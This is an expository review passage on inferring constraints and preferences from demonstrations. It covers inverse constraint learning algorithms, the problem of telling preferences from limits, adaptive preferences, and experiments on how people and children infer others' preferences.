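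Inverse constrained reinforcement learning extends the idea to continuous states and actions. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes a version with two alternating steps. First, a learner is trained to collect as much reward as it can under the current estimate of the constraint. A second program then adjusts the constraint to separate the states the learner visited from those the expert visited. In the ten-hour example, the learner begins with eight hours of A, which the person never does, so the constraint comes to exclude eight. The learner moves on to seven, nine, six, ten and five hours, until four is the best option left. The constraint never comes to exclude three hours, because the learner gets more reward from four and so never tries three.

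The learned constraint may cover more than the failures the expert wanted to avoid. A car travelling fast two metres from a wall has not crashed, but the driver can no longer prevent a crash. Good drivers avoid that state too, so the method marks it as forbidden. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal version of the method recovers exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable. The method may also forbid safe states that the expert avoids for other reasons.

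Methods based on the Kuhn-Tucker conditions need less data because they apply those conditions directly to the demonstration. With θ = 3, the marginal utility of A after four hours is 3/5, and that of B after six hours is 1/7. A person free to do more of A would do so, so some limit on A must bind at four hours, with a multiplier of 3/5 − 1/7, or 0.46. The observer can locate the limit from a single day's choices if the person made no mistake.

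### A constraint-learning algorithm step by step

These methods usually require the observer to know how actions change the state, and many inverse constrained learning methods need trial runs that may break the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, try to avoid both requirements with an algorithm called Counterfactual KKT. It starts from demonstrations that respect the constraint and a known reward function, and proceeds as follows:

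1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. Train another to estimate how much reward an expert goes on to collect from each state.
2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and create 64 variations by adding random changes to the actions. Simulate the original and the variations with the first network.
3. Add up the reward from each simulation, including the estimated reward after its last step. Keep the variations that do better than the original.
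4. Train a third network to represent the constraint. Its output should be above zero for forbidden states and at or below zero for permitted ones. One part of the training raises the average output along the variations from step 3. The other part uses the demonstrations, which must be feasible and should roughly satisfy the Kuhn-Tucker conditions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new stretches and variations.

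In the third step, the algorithm infers that any alternative that would have given the expert more reward must have been infeasible. For the person with θ = 3, five hours of A would raise utility from 6.77 to 7.17, so the algorithm would treat five hours as infeasible. Three hours would lower utility, so the algorithm can't tell whether three hours was feasible.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the argument holds if the expert is optimal and the predictions and estimates of later reward are exact. They don't expect real cases to meet these conditions. If the expert merely overlooked a better action, the algorithm would forbid that action, which is another case of choice set misspecification.

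In four simulated mazes, the forbidden area the algorithm learned overlapped with the true one by 71 per cent on average (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). An earlier method, ICSDICE, reached 43 per cent, even though it also had data from behaviour that might break the constraint. The researchers then tested five simulated robots with hidden limits on speed, position or joint movement. The first two columns of figures below give the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which a robot trained with the learned constraint broke the true one.

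| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | With a fitted reward | With fitted reward gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint speed | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

In the last two columns, a neural network replaces the known reward function. The researchers trained the first network to match the true reward values. Violations rose for all five robots, and for two of them the algorithm did worse than ICSDICE. The Kuhn-Tucker conditions use the reward's gradient, which can have a large error even when the error in the reward is small. Matching the true gradients as well reduced the violations, but for three robots they remained well above the original figures. Both networks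 learned from the true reward. Inferring a reward from behaviour would be harder, since the same behaviour must then also reveal the constraint.

### Human demonstrators and chosen demonstrations

The demonstrations in those tests came from computer programs, but Papadopoulos and Vouros collected theirs from people, who steered simulated vehicles with a keyboard. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, had 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks and access to the reward but not the safety costs. It estimates how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations, penalizes unfamiliar states, and discourages valuing them above the most similar demonstrated state, but it doesn't try to recover the constraint.

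SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30 to 92 per cent compared with a program that ignored safety. The people had a safety cost of zero in every task and earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four. In the first task, they earned 11.4 points, while SafeQIL earned 5.3 with a safety cost of 34. Two earlier methods that infer constraints explicitly sometimes did worse than the program that ignored safety. Avoiding whatever people didn't do helps, but it gives up much of the reward they could collect safely.

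A demonstration reveals a limit only if it reaches that limit. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the learner choose where each demonstration starts and ends. The algorithm keeps a statistical model of where obstacles might be. It finds a possible obstacle edge where the model's uncertainty is high, then picks start and end points for which the shortest safe path would probably touch that edge. After each round, it updates the model and chooses again.

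In simulations of a wheeled vehicle with three sets of obstacles, this approach correctly classified 99.6 to 100 per cent of sampled points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.9 to 99.1 per cent when start and end points were chosen at random. For a simulated quadcopter, it classified 99.2 per cent correctly, compared with 94.2 per cent for random points. The learner was given the demonstrator's goal, a short path, and the demonstrator in these simulations was a program that solved for one.

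Days when the limit on A binds help an observer find that limit, but to learn the reward parameter θ, the observer needs days when it doesn't bind.

### Telling a preference from a constraint

If we know neither θ nor the closing time, the Kuhn-Tucker conditions for four hours of A and six of B reduce to

θ = 5/7 + 5μ

where μ is the multiplier on a possible limit at four hours. A known θ gives μ, and a known absence of limits gives θ. With neither, there is one equation for two unknowns. A person with θ = 5/7 and no limit behaves exactly like a person with θ = 3 who has to leave after four hours. More days under the same conditions repeat the same equation. This is the converse of the earlier result that a known constraint can be rewritten as a penalty in the reward.

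Some methods avoid the problem by trying to learn less. CoCoRL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros describe briefly, learns a set of safe behaviours without knowing the rewards. It assumes that the safe set is convex, meaning that anything between two safe behaviours is also safe. If a person has done one hour of A on some days and four on others, then two or three hours must also be safe. But the observer can't tell whether five hours is unsafe or the person just doesn't want to do that much.

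The observer has to change something or find out more to tell the two explanations apart. The next table adds a third person, who wants exactly four hours of A.

| Situation | θ = 5/7, no limit | θ = 3, four-hour limit | Wants exactly four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten-hour day | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each hour of A needs half an hour of travel | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Twenty hours instead of ten | 8.2 | 4 | 4 |
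| Ten hours, closing time removed | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A change in incentives can help the observer tell whether a person is at a limit. If extra travel makes A less attractive, the person without a limit cuts back, while the person at the limit still wants more than four hours and stays at four. Kim and colleagues, whose work Yang and Sibai build on, use a similar idea when they learn one constraint from several tasks, because the rewards differ between tasks while the constraint stays the same. Not responding is weaker evidence than responding, since a person who wants exactly four hours doesn't respond either.

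Removing the closing time separates the person with θ = 3 from the other two, because only that person stays longer. Lengthening the day identifies the person with θ = 5/7, who uses part of the extra time for A. Together, the two changes separate all three people. Often, though, the observer cannot remove a limit.

The observer can learn about the feasible set directly by looking up the opening hours, asking the person why they left, or noticing that they once tried to stay and couldn't. Barseghyan and colleagues similarly call for data that directly measure which options people considered. In their insurance example, a record of the deductibles each agent quoted would show whether a household was ever offered the $250 deductible, but not whether it thought about every option on the list. Someone would have to ask the household that, and people don't always remember what they overlooked.

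## From fitted utilities to human values

Suppose the observer has everything the earlier methods require. They know the feasible set and have watched the person on some twenty-hour days, and the interior choices on those days consistently give θ = 15. That number summarises the person's choices, but it describes what the person values only if their errors can be separated from their preferences, the feasible set didn't itself produce those preferences, and a utility function can express what they care about.

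### Telling errors from preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) uses "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all their habits and biases. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

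They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial, since one possible planner returns the observed policy for every reward function. In the ten-hour example, what we learn from a day spent entirely on A depends on the planner:

| How the person decides | What ten hours of A shows about θ |
|---|---|
| Takes the best feasible option | at least 11 |
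| Takes the worst feasible option | at most 1 |
| Does A out of habit, whatever it is worth | nothing |

A person who minimises this utility function always chooses one end of the scale, so an interior choice on a longer day would rule that explanation out. But it wouldn't rule out someone whose utility is −U, who dislikes both activities, A much more than B, and always picks what they dislike most. Minimising −U leads to the same behaviour as maximising U on days of any length and under any limits, so varying the environment, which resolved several earlier ambiguities, can't distinguish the two.

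This matters for a system that acts on what it infers. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy. Without assumptions about the planner, any policy the system follows has at least half the maximum possible regret under some reward function. For example, with two options and rewards between −1 and 1, the maximum regret is 2. Tossing a coin keeps the expected regret to 1, and no rule can guarantee less.

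### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several hypotheses fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because a short program can build them from the policy:

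- A planner that always follows the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything. This person wants nothing.
- A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This person never makes a mistake.
- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This person makes a mistake every time.

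Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, but they would already have to know the true pair.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that any planner and reward we would find reasonable must be considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A realistic planner has to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, and some participants in a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky changed their minds about it after hearing an argument. We can't answer such questions from the policy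 alone. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the problem of reversed signs remains, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.

### Normative assumptions and richer data

People often agree about what someone wants and where that person has gone wrong. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope a few such assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest.

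Most of the methods in earlier sections already rely on an assumption about how people's choices relate to their preferences. Boltzmann-rational choice, for example, makes better options more likely, which rules out a person who always picks the worst. Few people would object to that, but the model also treats every mistake as random. Shah and colleagues propose learning people's biases from data along with their preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that we can't be sure of learning the right biases unless we first assume limits on the kinds of error people can make.

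Other kinds of data can help if we know how they relate to preferences. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, note that a choice shows the direction of a preference but little of its strength, whereas faster decisions indicate stronger preferences. Decision speed could therefore supply the information about strength that an observer lacks at a corner. Someone with θ = 12 might hesitate before giving up B for the day, while someone with θ = 100 probably wouldn't. But a person who does A out of habit would also decide quickly.

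Asking people has a similar limitation. The theorem already assumes the observer knows the person's complete policy, which can include everything the person would say in reply to a question. "I'd rather be doing B" is evidence about θ only if we assume people usually mean what they say.

### A model of temptation and false belief

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) makes specific assumptions about how people err. Its simulated agent may have false beliefs, and it discounts hyperbolically, multiplying the value of a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 per day, it prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, it switches to the $100. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this switch, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer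 which combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and random noise best explain the agent's actions.

Such discounting can put someone at a corner. Suppose a person values A and B equally, so θ = 1, but the benefits of B arrive ten days late, as they might with exercise. With k = 1, B has a weight of only 1/11 on the day of the choice, so the person spends all ten hours on A. An observer who ignores discounting concludes that θ is at least 11.

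If the same person planned that day a month ahead, the weights would be 1/31 and 1/41, and the plan would include 5.8 hours of A. An observer who knew both the plan and what happened could work out that k is at least 1 and that θ is between 0.99 and 1. Treating the undiscounted utilities as the person's values and the discounting as an error is again a normative assumption.

Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judgements about drawings of someone walking to lunch. In one drawing, the walker takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but comes to a doughnut shop and eats there instead. In another, the walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The researchers told 120 participants that the walker knew the area and showed them earlier trips to the café. These participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided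 it.

Another 71 people, who didn't have this background, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs (for example, that the walker didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop) and simple preferences more often than temptation. The same three types of explanation scored highest for the model and for the participants.

In a further test, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 participants, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This result is compatible with an even split, so it is only weak evidence for the model's conclusion, but it suggests that people don't simply assume that someone values most what they choose most often.

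The walker was fictional, so none of these tests could show whether the model or the participants were right. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgement.

### Preferences that adapt to the feasible set

Comparing someone's choices under different limits assumes that θ stays the same when the limits change. But people may come to want what they can get. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, describes adaptive preferences as those people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling back their desires to what is possible or probable. Elster (1983) named *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's account, people's preferences adapt unconsciously, in reaction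 to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

Consider a woman who grew up under a ban on girls attending school. Let A be housework and B study. As a girl she would have divided her ten hours equally, with θ = 1. The ban forced her to spend all ten on housework, so its multiplier was 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. Over the years she lost interest in studying, and her θ rose to 15.

When the ban ends, she still does ten hours of housework. With twenty hours available she would do 19.6, which gives a θ of exactly 15. The estimate is correct, she has made no error, and the observer knows her feasible set. The multiplier on the ban had fallen to zero before it ended, because by then she wouldn't have studied even if allowed. An economist who used this multiplier to measure how much the ban harmed her would conclude that it did no harm.

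Elster argues that if people's preferences adapted completely, any policy would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying preferences couldn't tell us which policy to choose. He also thinks adaptation undermines autonomy. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) attributes the problem to the influence being hidden from the person, who therefore hasn't really decided on the preference for herself.

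Amartya Sen emphasises people's interests. According to the IEA's *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, he holds that people in oppressive circumstances, such as unequal households, may accept their lot and expect less, so their choices aren't a reliable guide to what is best for them. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) defends a list of central capabilities (things every person should be able to do or be), even though many women have not wanted some of them for themselves.

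A woman who could always have studied but preferred housework might also have a θ of 15. Records of earlier choices, or of similar women who never faced a ban, could help show how the preference arose, but not whether to discount it.

### The charge of paternalism

An observer who decides that the woman's real θ is 1 will act against what she now says and does. Some theories respond to adaptation by setting stricter conditions on the desires that count towards well-being. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that these theories may encourage policies that override people's actual desires. Disabled people know their own lives best, but they face this problem when others dismiss their satisfaction with those lives as mere adaptation.

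Adapting can also be sensible. A dancer who takes up chess after an injury and comes to love it has not made a mistake. Some philosophers therefore accept an adaptive preference if the person endorses it on reflection. The dancer's preference passes this test, but the woman's may pass too, especially if she has never known anyone who studied. Sen recommends public deliberation, which at least gives her a say and exposes her to other views.

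Nussbaum concedes that her list goes against some women's own preferences. She replies that the political goal is capability, not actual functioning, so people should have the options and decide for themselves whether to use them. In this example, that means judging the woman's feasible set as well as her choice. The school should stay open, and she should be free to do ten hours of housework.

If keeping an option open costs little, doing so avoids having to choose between θ = 1 and θ = 15. When money is short, someone still has to decide which options are worth paying for, and a decision based on the woman's own choices would give little weight to the school.

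### Moral limits and incommensurable values

People also rule out some options themselves. Suppose A is sales work, and after four hours the salesperson could persuade the remaining customers only by lying. The salesperson has θ = 3 but refuses to lie, so they stop at four hours instead of the eight they would otherwise choose. An observer who knows θ would correctly infer a limit at four hours with a multiplier of 0.46, as with the closing time. But this limit is part of what the salesperson values, so removing it would not benefit them. A system that mistook it for an outside obstacle might offer to write the lies itself.

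The observer could instead include the refusal in the utility function as a penalty of 0.46 for each hour of A. This also predicts four hours, but it implies that higher pay would outweigh the refusal. If better pay raised θ to 9, the model would predict 8.8 hours, whereas a person who would not lie for any amount would still stop at four. Raising the pay can therefore separate the two explanations, but it cannot distinguish a strict refusal from a reluctance that only pay above the highest level tried would overcome.

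A moral objection also looks the same as a closing time in a person's choices, although the person might ask for longer opening hours but has no wish to get round a moral objection.

Tan and colleagues argue more broadly against equating values with preferences. In their view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as "cruel" and "honest" that both describe and evaluate. A utility function represents the resulting ranking but not the reasons for it. It also puts everything on one scale, although some values may be incommensurable, meaning they cannot be compared on a common scale.

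In the ten-hour example, a person might be unable to weigh A against B any more precisely than a θ between 0.5 and 2. They would then have no overall preference between any two divisions of the day with three to seven hours of A. An observer who saw them choose three hours of A one day and seven the next might estimate that θ is 1 and treat the variation as error. But this person has no definite θ, unlike in partial identification, where the person has one that the data don't reveal.

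Tan and colleagues conclude that reward learning is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. For other tasks, they want AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles, such as the role of assistant, and they want the people affected to agree on those standards.

They present this as a broad review rather than a decisive argument, and acknowledge rational choice theory's success in economics. A fitted θ may predict the salesperson's hours well. Their criticism applies most strongly to a system that tries to increase the fitted utility, since it might do so by removing a limit that the person cares about. A standard against helping anyone lie would prevent this, though someone would still have to find out which standards people accept.

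### How people infer preferences from the available options

If people share assumptions that let them infer one another's preferences, experiments should reveal some of those assumptions. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people’s preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students 47 cards. Each card showed a set of options and the one someone chose, which always included an item X. The options were bags of sweets for one group and sets of electric shocks for the other. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X or, with the shocks, could tolerate it.

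The researchers compared these rankings with the predictions of a model that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, adds up the utilities of the items in each option, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the utility of X. They also tested parts of the calculation separately. The table gives the rank correlations with the students' average rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Basis for the ranking | Sweets | Shocks |
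|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| How likely the choice is if X is the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How unlikely the choice is overall | 0.74 | 0.59 |

An observer who uses the rule in the second row ignores alternative explanations. If there was only one option, the observer treats the choice as very strong evidence that the person likes X, even though the choice was certain either way. The students ranked the five cards with only one option lowest and eight cards on which every option included X slightly higher, although in the model both kinds are equally uninformative.

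The model needed no fitting to the rankings. For sweets, a regression on ten features of the choices, such as the number of rejected options, could not match it. For shocks, however, a regression with a single feature did better than the model for 21 of 39 students. Many of these students may have used a simpler rule.

In another experiment, 30 participants judged pairs of choosers. The participants took repeated identical choices as stronger evidence of a preference, which would make no sense if they thought people always choose the best option.

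Children also take the available options into account. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) applied a similar model to an experiment by Kushnir and colleagues, in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box. Each child then chose one of three toys for the squirrel, and did the whole task twice. On average, children chose the red disc 0.96 times out of two when the box held only red discs, 1.29 times when half the toys were red discs, and 1.67 times when only 18 per cent were. An indifferent squirrel picking at random would take five red discs about once in 32 tries from the half-red box, but only about once in 5,300 from the 18 per cent box.

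The model closely matched the children's choices, with a mean squared error of 0.008. It treats choices from the all-red box as uninformative, but the children picked the red disc somewhat more often than the 0.67 times expected by chance, though the difference was not statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought the squirrel was free to take nothing, which would make even those choices informative. The children had to judge which options were feasible, like the earlier observer who was unsure about the closing time.

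Even younger children seem to notice when someone has no alternative. Ma and Xu showed 16-month-olds an actor who chose a boring toy six times. The children later offered the actor a boring toy rather than an exciting one in 44 per cent of cases if exciting toys had outnumbered boring ones, but in only 9 per cent if the boring toy had been the only option.

These experiments show that people give less weight to choices with few or no alternatives, but not that people infer real preferences accurately. The choosers were puppets, actors or hypothetical people, and the researchers checked observers' inferences against a model instead of against anyone's known preferences. The observers also usually saw the options, which they might have to guess in ordinary life. When people have little evidence about others' preferences, they tend to rely on their own, and *Prior preferences beneficially influence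 social and non-social learning* reports that earlier studies found that this influence persists despite contrary evidence.

Infants showed a similar tendency in an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik. The infants watched an actor enjoy broccoli and show disgust at crackers, which they themselves preferred. Only 12.5 per cent of the 14-month-olds' offers to the actor were broccoli, compared with 69 per cent of the 18-month-olds'. Lucas and colleagues suggest that infants may begin with the simpler theory that everyone likes the same things and abandon it as they see more disagreement. Data can correct this preference for simplicity because the two theories predict different choices, whereas the planners in Mindermann and Armstrong's argument all predict the same ones.

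### Situations a person has never faced

Even a perfect record of someone's choices covers only a small part of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He has never had to choose whether to have a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone could guess that he doesn't want one. Statistical prediction from similar cases works for music recommendations but is less reliable for highly personal situations, and unprecedented outcomes have no similar cases to predict from.

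His proposal uses Bayesian theory of mind, in which an observer infers the beliefs and values that best explain someone's actions. He extends it to infer values from other values. People want many things because of what they lead to, so the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is its intrinsic value and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes to the expected value from a further outcome xᵢ, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose a person gives having flu a value of −10 and avoiding it a value of 0, and believes that vaccination lowers the risk from 25 to 5 per cent. If they attach no intrinsic value to vaccination, its value is −0.5 − (−2.5), or 2. For someone who believes they are immune anyway, it is zero.

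The observer can also work backward from the vaccination to a wish to avoid flu, and then infer what else would protect the person's health. A standard utility function might record only that the person likes being vaccinated.

The difference matters when circumstances change. If a student spends ten hours revising on the day before an exam and none playing the piano, the logarithmic utility function predicts that the student will revise for at least 19.2 hours of a free twenty-hour day after the exam, the same figure as for A. If the student valued revision only for its effect on the result, de Font-Reaulx's formula predicts no revision that day.

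The proposal still requires the observer to know the person's intrinsic values and beliefs. If someone got vaccinated only because their employer insisted, for example, the inference about flu would be wrong. De Font-Reaulx offers a formula and examples but no experimental test.

He also disagrees with Tan and colleagues about the structure of values. He cites neuroscience as evidence that the brain calculates expected value in a common currency, whereas they argue that some values can't be put on one scale. His formula could represent the salesperson's refusal to lie only as a large penalty on lying, which a large enough benefit would outweigh.

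De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do when a value depends on a false belief. His example is a person who values smoking only because they wrongly think it has little effect on their health. The formula gives smoking a positive value if it uses the person's own beliefs and a negative value if it uses accurate ones. A system that helps them smoke respects their present choice, while one that refuses relies on its own judgement of what they would want if they knew more.
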